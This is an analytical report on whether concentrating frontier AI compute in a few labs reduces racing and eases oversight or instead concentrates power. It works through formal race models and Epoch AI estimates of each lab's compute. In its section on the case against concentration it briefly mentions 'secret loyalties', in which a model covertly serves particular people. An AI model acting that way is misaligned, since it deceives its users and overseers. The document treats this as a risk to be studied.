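# Concentrating frontier compute in a few well-funded labs: effects on racing, oversight, safety work and power

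## What concentrating frontier compute means, and the arguments on each side

Compute is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips, which companies use to research, train and run AI models. A handful of companies use very large amounts of it, and people who study AI disagree about whether this makes the world safer. One side expects a few rich labs to race each other less than many would, to be easier for governments to watch, and to have money to spare for safety work. The other side worries about the power of whoever controls those labs, and about pooled compute bringing advanced AI before anyone is ready for it. The two sides often mean different things by "concentration".

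### Compute and its price

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts as the model works through huge quantities of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy once it has been published. Compute comes from chips, which sit in data centres that can cover several football fields, and while one company is using them nobody else can.

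Labs want so many chips because of an empirical pattern called the scaling law. A model's error E (for a language model, how badly it predicts the next word) has tended to fall as a power of the compute C used to train it, roughly E = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each time the error is cut by the same fraction, the compute required grows by the same multiple. If ten times the compute removed a fifth of the error, removing a fifth of what remained would take a hundred times the original amount. This kind of progress is fairly dependable, but it gets more expensive at every step. Scaling laws are less good at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

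Besides training the finished model, labs use compute to run many experiments to test ideas and to answer customers' requests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so a lab that gives more to one has less for the others.

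Few companies can keep up with the cost. Sastry and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2023 the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers covered the difference by spending more. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a figure cited in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Market leaders also have advantages that help them stay large. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, they can spread the one-off cost of a model over more customers and train later models on the data those customers generate.

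Concentration need not leave only one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the leading Western developers, argues that if total revenue is more than twice the cost of building a leading system, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Similarly, n equal developers can cover their costs as long as total revenue exceeds n times the cost of building one system.

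A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Because the definition is based on capability, it includes a Chinese lab with modest resources and competitive models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Such comparisons use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A newer chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100e. The compute a lab uses also differs from what its company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, largely from hyperscalers, the biggest data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Google owns far more chips than are available to its own lab.

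### Three senses of concentration

Concentration can mean that there are few frontier labs, that those labs use a large share of the world's compute, or that the first lab is far ahead of the second. Compute can be highly concentrated in one of these senses and not at all in another, though people often treat them as the same. Two invented worlds illustrate the difference.

| | Two equal labs | One leader, four weak followers |
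|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier labs | 2 | 5 |
| Their share of world compute | 60% (30% each) | 28% (20% for the leader, 2% for each follower) |
| Lead of the first lab over the second | none | 12 months |

The world with two equal labs is more concentrated than the world with one leader when measured by the number of labs or their combined compute, but less concentrated when measured by the gap between first and second. It is not obvious which world is safer. With two equal labs, a government has only two companies to inspect, but each company knows it could lose the race by having one slow month. With one leader, that lab could stop for most of a year and still be ahead if its managers chose to, but no rival could check them if they chose something else. Over 70% of the chips in the leader's world are also outside the five labs, and another company could use them for frontier work.

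Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced labs together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other kinds of model. So a few labs can lead the industry without holding most of the compute.

### The case for a few large labs

Most writers on the subject describe labs as racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse firms competing to reach AGI first. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, explains the term as systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Gan instead uses two milestones: an "Automated Coder", which automates machine-learning engineering,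 and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which surpasses human scientists in every domain. Forethought is especially concerned with the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. These differences matter for any claim about who wins the race, because the first lab to automate coding might not be the first to surpass scientists in every domain, which happens a year and a half later in Gan's full-speed scenario.

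Race dynamics are the pressure on each lab to cut safety work because a rival may finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the logic of an early formal model by Armstrong and colleagues: a lab that skimps on safety improves its chance of winning, which gives every other lab a reason to skimp too. A catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it, so each has reason to count only its own share of the damage. With fewer labs, each has fewer rivals to outrun and bears a larger share of the damage. Models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support the claim that additional labs make each lab race harder.

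A large lead could ease the pressure to race even if the number of labs stayed the same. A lab that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on testing and still finish first. Forethought makes this point about the United States and China, and notes that, oddly, speeding up now might allow a slower pace later, when safety work is most valuable. The benefit depends largely on whether the leader would use the time that way, which nothing obliges it to do.

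Competition can also improve safety. Forethought gives three examples of this "race to the top": rivals scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. A merger would weaken all three effects. Merging the American labs would also leave their Chinese competitors in the race, and might prompt them to work faster.

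The argument about oversight is about how much governments and independent evaluators can learn about what a lab trains, runs and finds. Frontier compute is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues point out that the data centres are large and use a lot of power, and that officials can count chips, which together allow a rough estimate of what a company could train. If only three or four companies do frontier work, a small regulator can get to know each of them well and has fewer places to look for a dangerous training run.

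I would be easy to credit the number of labs with too much here.

Large data centres are easy to spot however many labs share them, and a regulator could also ask for reports from the few cloud companies that rent out most of the chips. A satellite picture of a building shows nothing about the model inside. To learn about the model, a regulator needs the owner to report on it or let somebody in, and a lab with few competitors is no more obliged to do either.

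Safety research and protecting model weights from theft both require compute and staff. A rich lab can pay for both, but one that is struggling to keep up may have little left for either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that whether extra resources per firm raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms, and the Harris School of Public Policy explains that the extra money can help safety where firms are few. In either case, AGI arrives sooner. On security, Forethought expects the weights of one large project to be harder to steal than those of several smaller ones, because it has fewer separate systems to defend and more to spend on each. The large project would also be a more tempting target, however. Even with a large budget, managers still have to choose to spend on safety rather than on more capabilities research.

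### The case against

The most serious objection is power concentration, meaning that a few people or bodies control decisive economic, political or military means. Forethought makes this argument about an extreme case, a single Western project. Without competitors, the project has no commercial reason to sell its best systems and can keep them to itself. Fewer outsiders have the skill to expose malpractice, including "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves particular people. The project and the government also grow closer, so neither is much of a check on the other. In the worst case, this could lead to a coup and possibly a permanent dictatorship. Formal safeguards offer limited protection, because a project that shares access only as a matter of policy can change the policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell to survive.

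Three competing labs would pose less of this danger, unless one drew far ahead. How much less depends on how long a lead lasts. RAND, an American policy research organisation, contrasts two positions. The first is that rivals invest and imitate, so an early advantage in AGI erodes, and the main uncertainty is how quickly. The second is that AGI may differ from past technologies in ways that let the leader stay ahead permanently.

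Oversight only partly addresses the worry about power. Sastry and colleagues warn that public authority over large amounts of compute is itself a form of centralised control, and that powerful companies may try to capture it for their own ends.

Concentration might also bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time for safety research and legislation. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a few firms with little competition earn more than many firms on thin margins, and so gather the resources for a stronger model faster. They can also use their bargaining power to press chip suppliers and skilled workers for better terms. Pooling compute has a similar effect, since one project can then use chips that rivals would otherwise have divided.

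This objection is in tension with the claim about racing, because labs with fewer rivals should feel less hurry but richer labs should move faster. The net effect on when AGI arrives could go either way. Forethought adds that a merged project might be slowed by bureaucracy and by having fewer new ideas. Even if AGI did come earlier, the leader might have a larger lead, which it could use to be more cautious. Which effect is larger depends on when an extra month does the most good and whether the leader would take it.

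The last objection is that concentration could create single points of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, when the same model is used in applications across healthcare, finance and education, one fault can affect all of them at once. This risk depends on how many models the world relies on, and only indirectly on who has the chips. More labs might also bring less variety than their number suggests, since the same report notes that separately developed models can share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways.

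### Concentrated compared with what?

An industry of three labs is concentrated compared with one of thirty, but dispersed compared with a single state project. A few large labs look better on racing and oversight than many evenly matched commercial labs, but worse on power. This ranking can change when they are compared with a different alternative.

Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model. Releasing such a model spreads access widely, but the developer gives up control over who uses it and for what. Gan considers a purer form of openness in which every lab publishes its research findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the reward for speed disappears and all the labs slow down, however many there are. Actual releases come late and leave things out, as Gan acknowledges, and foreign rivals can read them too.

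A few commercial labs keep power more divided than a single state-backed project would. Forethought leans towards keeping several Western projects for that reason, but stresses how uncertain this judgement is. It also holds that how well either arrangement is designed probably matters more than which one is chosen.

Even a race among three labs looks reckless compared with a slower world in which every lab works under a common limit on the pace of research. In Gan's model, one lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Such a rule is presumably easier to negotiate and check among three labs than among thirty, so someone could support having few labs if it leads to such a rule and oppose it otherwise.

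## Two models of how the number of labs affects safety

Whether fewer labs would race less is easier to examine in a mathematical model, where one can change the number of labs and hold everything else fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a budget between speed and safety. Both models mostly favour having fewer developers, but this conclusion depends a good deal on who is able to cause a disaster. Another model with a different assumption about this gives the opposite result.

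The percentages below are not forecasts. They follow from invented values, and only the comparisons between them mean anything.

### Teams that can win by cutting corners

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of n teams has a capability c, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety level 0.3, which scores 0.4 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

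Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Safety can vary only between 0 and 1, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions, whereas if µ is 0.1, dropping them is almost the only way to win.

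The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this case, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

With nothing to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's AI, worth s(1 − e) to the team, with its own, worth s, so the gain is se per win and εse/µ overall. The cost is that the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins have now become riskier by ε, which makes ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

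se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Disaster risk = 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams reduces the harm each team expects from its own carelessness, because each is less likely to win, but it doesn't change what a team gains by skimping on safety.

Under this formula, each merger reduces risk more when fewer teams remain. Going from thirty teams to three lowers the risk from 97% to 67%, and going from three to two lowers it by another 17 percentage points. In this version of the race, an industry that has already shrunk to a few labs could still gain most of the possible reduction in risk from further mergers.

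### What a lead buys, and what rivals know

Real labs know something about each other's capabilities because they can try competitors' products and compare test results. So Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows every team's capability. In this case, the outcome depends mostly on how far the first team is ahead of the second.

If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would give it an AI worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two values are equal when s = Δ/e. This is the most careful the leader can be, because with any more caution, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, a lead of 0.4 allows 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

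In this model, the leading lab takes more precautions when its lead is larger, so a tie is very dangerous. Two exactly equal labs would take no precautions, while one lab with four distant followers could be perfectly safe. Having fewer labs helps here only because the top two are then likely to be further apart. With n labs, the average lead is µ/(n + 1). When e and µ are both 1, the risk is 67% for two labs and 83% for five. The leader uses its lead for safety because the model gives it no other use for that lead, whereas a real lab would have other uses.

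Between these extremes, each team might know its own capability and nobody else's. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1, or complete safety if x is larger than K. Averaging over the capability of the winner gives two formulas for the risk:

- when µ is less than K, the risk is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)K];
- when µ is K or more, it is Kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ].

The table compares the three states of knowledge. Each cell gives the risk with two teams and then with five.

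| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Only its own | 67%, 83% | 56%, 72% | 4.7%, 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 12%, 27% |

Five teams are safer than two in one cell, where teams know only their own capability, e = 0.5 and µ = 4. The risk there is about 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. However, this is a weak argument for having more labs.

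The advantage never exceeds about 1.7 percentage points and appears only once µ passes about 3.8, when the risk is already down to about 5%. At µ = 1, having five teams instead of two raises the risk by 17 percentage points.

In the bottom row of the table, with five teams and µ = 4, letting the teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 4% to 27%. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is careless only if every team is weak, which is very unlikely with a wide range of abilities. When all capabilities are public, the winner is careless whenever the second team is close behind, which happens much more often. But at e = 0.5 and µ = 1, this knowledge lowers the risk for both two teams and five, because some teams find out that they are too far apart to be worth racing.

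Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that the harmful result also depends on a strong assumption in the older model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In their model, if two teams' scores differ by d, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. For a difference of 0.1, the leader wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

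Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a noisier race, teams that learn they are far apart become more careful, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. Emery and colleagues suggest that the route to advanced AI affects which kind of race it is. If progress comes from scaling up known methods with more compute, today's gap is likely to decide the winner. If it depends on finding a new algorithm, the race is noisier. Labs should therefore worry most about what their rivals know when compute almost entirely determines the outcome. These findings don't count against sharing information with a regulator that keeps it confidential.

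### Firms that divide a budget

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a fixed ability and decides how careful to be, and one team always wins. The model leaves out money and dates. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

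In the first case modeled, the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher. Merging firms without adding resources would delay AGI and lower that risk. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that pooling compute would hasten AGI, but it no longer applies if a merged lab uses its chips more productively than the separate labs did, or if its size lets it raise money for more chips.

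The number of firms also affects what AGI is worth to each of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that reaching AGI safely is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and that doom is worth −100 to every firm. If the risk of doom is 5%, winning is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. At a risk of 20%, it is worth 8 − 20, or −12. The value reaches zero at a risk of one in eleven. The risk rises with the number of firms, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number at which it passes this point the critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below that size and to lose above it, but they race even when they expect to lose.

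They carry on because staying out doesn't protect them. In the example, a firm that drops out while a rival builds an equally risky AGI expects −20, which is worse than −12. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it can't choose that on its own. The Harris School of Public Policy suggests this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why firms might sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry.

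A worse catastrophe does not weaken the incentive to race. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, winning at a 20% risk would be worth −192 and losing −200. The lab would still be 8 better off racing, because the expected loss from catastrophe is 200 whether it wins or loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar cancellation for the decision about when to deploy an AGI, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. The cancellation depends on every lab being equally dangerous. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a stronger reason to race. With the loss from catastrophe back at 100, a lab that put its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20% would value winning at −1 and losing at −20, so it would be 19 better off racing instead of 8.

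### More money for each lab

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the critical market size also determines how giving every firm more resources, rather than dividing a fixed pool differently, affects the risk of doom. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but they lower the risk when the market is smaller than the critical size and raise it when the market is larger.

The likely reason is that a firm below the critical size sees AGI as worth having if it goes well, so it spends part of any extra money on improving the chance that it does. A firm above the critical size is racing mainly because others are, and more money lets it race harder. This weakens the case for large budgets, which often assumes that a lab's wealth is good for safety in itself. Even where wealth does help, it leaves less time for preparation outside the labs, such as legislation.

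The model also complicates proposals to limit compute. A cap on each firm's resources would delay AGI however many firms there are. In a crowded industry it would also lower the risk of doom, but with only a few firms it could raise that risk by taking away money they would have spent on safety. Dziuda, who helped develop the model, told the Harris School of Public Policy that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Whether today's leading labs are above or below the critical size depends on how they value the prize and the danger. An outsider can't observe this directly, so a regulator would have to guess whether a cap would raise or lower the risk.

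The model also includes two policies that don't require firms to merge. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors have less fear of being overtaken and slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a firm gains by promising to slow down and then not doing so. A government could also set up a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor would normally make matters worse, but this one offers a safer route to AGI and gives private firms a reason to be more cautious. The benefit would disappear if politicians later decided that their project had to finish first.

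### A pact needs the right gap

If a single firm's promise isn't believable, rivals might make a deal instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines when such a deal would work between two countries, using the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its example. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to pursue them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. In the AI version, the country that is behind stops its research towards transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In return, the leader shares its less advanced discoveries.

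Both sides benefit. The leader is certain to finish first and doesn't have to worry about accidents caused by its rival's research. The follower gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested. Paying the follower to stop would be less reliable, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the follower would expect this and refuse. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the follower can always threaten to start racing again.

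Whether the deal holds depends on how far the follower is behind the leader. In a case Stafford and Trager work through, where the gap is measured in discoveries, the deal holds only when the follower is two behind. A follower that is one behind breaks the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader breaks the deal because it expects to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It requires the stakes of the race to be high, because with low stakes the leader has too little reason to give something up for certainty.

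A very large gap can also end a race, without any deal, if the follower gives up. This happens when small advances are worth so little that research is worthwhile only for a country with a real chance of winning. It seems less likely in AI, where companies can sell each improvement long before anyone reaches AGI. If small advances are valuable enough, both sides keep racing whatever the gap.

A long lead lets the leader slow down at little risk, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it can also remove the leader's reason to accept a binding agreement. People who want one lab far ahead are therefore relying on that lab to restrain itself. A pact may be easier to reach between labs that are close but not level. How long leads last in practice can't be determined from a model.

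### Why two labs could be worse than five

Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a trailing lab can cause one too, adding labs can reduce the risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a race between two developers is the most dangerous and that additional competitors make it safer. He also co-authored the 2026 model in which more firms raise the risk, so the contrast comes from the models' assumptions rather than a difference in outlook.

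In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. If any player's x exceeds an unknown limit, all of them suffer the catastrophe. Otherwise, a player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how much an advantage in power counts. Each player's payoff is −1 for the catastrophe, π for winning and 0 for surviving without winning.

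A player that is more careful than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches. All players end up at the same level, and the one most eager to win determines what that level is. In Polborn's worked example, where risk rises in a straight line with x, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

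where π is the value the most eager player puts on winning. Suppose it is 0.1, so that winning is worth a tenth of what the catastrophe would cost. If α is 3, the risk is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If α is 30, so that a small advantage nearly always wins, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%.

The two models differ in when carelessness harms the lab that chooses it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins. Adding rivals makes that less likely, so each team expects less harm from being careless. In Polborn's model, a careless lab can destroy everyone, itself included, whether or not it was going to win. Adding rivals therefore hardly changes the harm a lab expects from its own carelessness, but it reduces the benefit, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide a crowded race.

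Polborn's result is less reliable for real industries because it assumes the most reckless player's eagerness stays fixed as the number of players grows. In practice, a larger group is more likely to include someone very reckless. If going from two players to five also doubled π from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk at α = 3 would rise from 6.7% to 8.5% instead of falling. Removing the most reckless lab might do more good than removing any two of the others.

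Emery and colleagues model cases between a disaster that depends only on the winner and one that depends on the most careless lab. They make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's precautions and everyone else's. Risk rises with the losers' weight, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners and every team can rely partly on the precautions of others. With two teams that know neither's capability, e and µ at 1 and the higher score certain to win, giving the loser half the weight raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Adding more teams raises it further, as in the original model. Letting losers cause harm is therefore not enough for extra labs to reduce risk. They do so in Polborn's model because one careless lab can undo everyone else's caution.

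Polborn's assumption seems closer to the truth for an accident that spreads worldwide from any lab's system. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption seems closer if one lab makes a sudden breakthrough that leaves the others irrelevant. Under both models, a single developer would be less reckless because it has no competitors. The models differ on the effect of going from five labs to two, which is closer to what an ordinary series of mergers would produce.

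### Useful safety, smaller prizes and the winner's power

All of these models assume that safety is a cost to the lab that provides it, which leaves out any "race to the top". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product, and expects strong competition to make companies spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident. The paper is much less hopeful about catastrophic risks that are unlikely and some way off. It argues that frontier companies neglect the research needed to understand these risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The models may therefore be a poor guide to everyday faults but a better one to the disasters they were built to describe.

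The value of winning is also disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It replies that racing endangers the racer too, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring a smaller reward than its supporters expect. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a less valuable victory means lower enmity (e). With µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 80% to 60% with five teams and from 50% to zero with two. Persuading labs that second place is tolerable could therefore reduce the risk considerably, especially where there are already few labs.

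Both models leave out power, which is a more serious omission for the question of concentration. Armstrong and colleagues count a safe AI as a success whoever controls it. Their model includes enmity, or how much the losers dislike the result, but it matters only by making teams less careful. The 2026 model has a trade-off between speed and the risk of doom, but no separate term for harm the winner might do to everyone else. In either model, a merger that prevented a catastrophe and gave one company control over a country would look like a clear improvement.

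We can roughly estimate how much this omission matters. Someone who considers a serious abuse of power by a sole developer to be as bad as the catastrophe should oppose a merger of the last two labs if it raises the chance of such an abuse by more than it lowers the risk of catastrophe. The merger could lower that risk by at most 6.7 percentage points in Polborn's milder example, and by as much as 50 in the first example from Armstrong and colleagues. Most mergers would look worthwhile if they removed 50 points of risk, but a fairly ordinary distrust of sole developers would be enough to reject one that removed 6.7.

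## The build-up of compute at five labs, and its effect on timelines

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the modeller chooses the size of each firm's budget. Real labs spend much of their budget on compute, and Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five largest users have. These estimates show how concentrated compute already is, and they allow a rough answer to the worry that concentrating it further would bring advanced AI sooner.

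### What the five labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures below for December 2025. They cover research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Epoch considers it 90% likely that each true figure lies within its interval.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
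| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times a partly guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chips in two well-documented data centres |

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into H100e. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. This gives roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.7 million at the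 end of 2025. A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million. The two methods use quite different evidence, so their agreement is reassuring.

The Anthropic figure is less certain. It is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. Anthropic's reported spending suggests an even smaller number, because it was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo implies about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, which may explain the gap. A total above a million H100e is plausible, because a single campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere.

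For Google DeepMind, Epoch starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned, estimates that 69% of them were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. The last step is the least certain, because Epoch has to guess how Google divides its compute. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to companies, so DeepMind's share of each half is unclear. Meta's estimate has the same problem, because the company uses a large number of chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. SpaceXAI's estimate is the most certain, although Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher figure, 635,000, to allow for the chance that part of an expansion was already running.

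### Concentrated in a group

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, of which OpenAI has 28%, DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the squares. A single lab with everything would score 1, and n equal labs would score 1/n. The five labs score

0.28² + 0.26² + 0.19² + 0.16² + 0.10² ≈ 0.22

which is what 4.5 equal labs would score. The intervals don't change this much. With DeepMind at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the score rises to 0.24, the same as 4.1 equal labs.

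So compute is concentrated in the group, but no single lab dominates it. OpenAI's median is only 10% above DeepMind's, a gap equal to less than a month of OpenAI's growth in 2025. If compute alone decided capability, this would be close to the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where everyone knows the top two teams are nearly level.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in these figures. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud firm, while Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025 were Amazon and Google. Only Google and Meta are among both the five largest owners and the five labs with the most compute.

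This gives the owners some power over the labs. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute while also investing in it, distributing its models and developing rival ones. Anthropic said its business could suffer if suppliers curtailed its compute or raised the price. Long contracts reduce that risk but could leave Anthropic paying for chips it doesn't need, since it would owe about 80% of the $518 billion it then expected to spend whether or not it used them. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that an updated prospectus raised the total to $895.4 billion through 2045. Anthropic is starting to lease chips directly and use dedicated data centres, which would make it less dependent on its competitors' clouds.

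Some labs rent compute from each other. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of the other data centre used for SpaceXAI's estimate, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for another 110,000 chips from October. Compute can therefore move from a trailing lab to a leading one without a merger, whenever the leader can earn more from it.

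### Room to grow, and how fast it is going

Epoch AI compared the five labs' compute use with the number of chips sold and found that the labs used less than half of the world's compute. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. About 16 million would have been running if installation lagged sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lagged by two. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the compute that was running. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's compute, and if their labs used half of that, they would add roughly another 15%.

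The later estimates for each lab are consistent with this, since 6.1 million is 38% of 16 million. The longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer chips running, so the five labs' share would rise to only about 47%.

That share is probably rising. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. If the combined share of all five labs grew at the same rate from 38%, it would reach 100% in a little over three years, by the spring of 2029.

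Newer figures suggest that the gap in growth rates has lasted. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the past year's growth in total compute capacity at 2.6 times. Spending and capacity can grow at different rates. Chip rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Anthropic may be paying SpaceX well above the usual rate, so some of the added spending went to higher prices rather than more compute. Newer chips have the opposite effect because they do more work per dollar.

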